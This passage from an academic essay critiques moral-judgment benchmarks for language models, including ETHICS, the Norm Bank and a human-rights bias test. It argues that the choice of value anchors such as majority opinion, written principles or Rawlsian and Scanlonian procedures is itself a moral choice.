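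These scores show that a pretrained model can work out what most labelers would say about conduct on which they agree. It might do so by judging right and wrong, or by predicting the opinion of a typical person. Telling these apart would require cases in which the typical person is mistaken. A benchmark that takes the majority's answer as correct has no such cases, and ETHICS also leaves out many cases on which people are divided. Mahbub and colleagues' results with political parties and countries show that models can predict a group's opinions when the prompt names the group, so it is a serious possibility that the model is predicting opinion here too.

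If a model were trained only on the writings of a slaveholding society and tested on labels from its citizens, ICM might reach 96% there too, and it would label slavery as acceptable.

The two benchmarks are also less independent than they look, because the Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS. ETHICS was public years before developers trained these models, so the models may have seen some of its answers. The results still have some use, since an assistant that knows what most people think about quitting a job without notice can give better advice about it. But agreement with people's judgments is evidence of moral truth only to the extent that those judgments are themselves evidence of it.

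A third test measured social bias. It combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Failing to affirm the right counted as an error. Pretrained models erred on 12.0% of the statements, chat models on 9.9%, and ICM on 4.1%.

Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a large reduction in bias, but a method that labeled every statement "True" would make no errors. ICM tends toward uniform labels when no consistency rule prevents them, as it did on Alpaca. The test would be more convincing if it included statements that a model should reject. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said that people "should have" a right. Some of the original errors may not have reflected prejudice, because "poor people have the right to own property" can also be a claim about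 what the law allows, and in some places that claim has been false.

### Anchors for values

Without observation, the available checks on moral judgments are people's judgments, written principles, and procedures for reaching agreement. Some check is needed because the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested often assigned nearly as much confidence to political opinions as to arithmetic.

Some philosophers already bring other people's judgments into reflective equilibrium. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit, for example, interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Others would use the public's judgments about particular cases but not its theories, partly because many people have no worked-out theory. Judgments about cases are also less likely to have been shaped by a philosopher's favorite principle. Whichever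 approach developers follow, they have to decide whom to ask and how to treat disagreement. ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases. Excluding every contested case would give a cleaner benchmark but remove the questions on which a model most needs guidance.

Written principles such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights make the intended values explicit. But one person's freedom of expression can conflict with another's privacy, and someone has to decide which matters more in a given case. If the model decides, it relies on its own judgments in the cases where people wanted something outside the model to check them.

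Rawls and Scanlon try to settle such conflicts fairly by asking what people could agree to. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rawls later gave up the hope that everyone would reach the same wide equilibrium, and looked instead for political principles that people with different religions and philosophies could each accept for their own reasons.

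These procedures depend on moral judgments too. Rawls said that if his imagined choice led to principles that clashed with our considered judgments, we should change the conditions of the choice, and Hare accused him of rigging the choice. Applying Scanlon's test requires a view of what counts as a reasonable objection. Scanlon argues more generally that no procedure can produce all our reasons, because we can't reason about them without using some substantive judgments.

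Choosing an anchor is therefore a moral choice. A developer who trains on majority opinion has decided how much minority views count, and one who relies on consent has decided whose consent matters. Testing the anchors against a moral benchmark would not settle which is best, because the benchmark's makers had to make the same kind of choice. Moral realism may not settle it either. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if there are moral facts, knowing many of them does not settle what to do.

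Mahbub and colleagues predict each group's answers separately, which avoids imposing one set of values on everyone. But when a user belongs to several groups that disagree, or asks about conduct that affects people outside those groups, someone still has to decide whose labels the model should follow.
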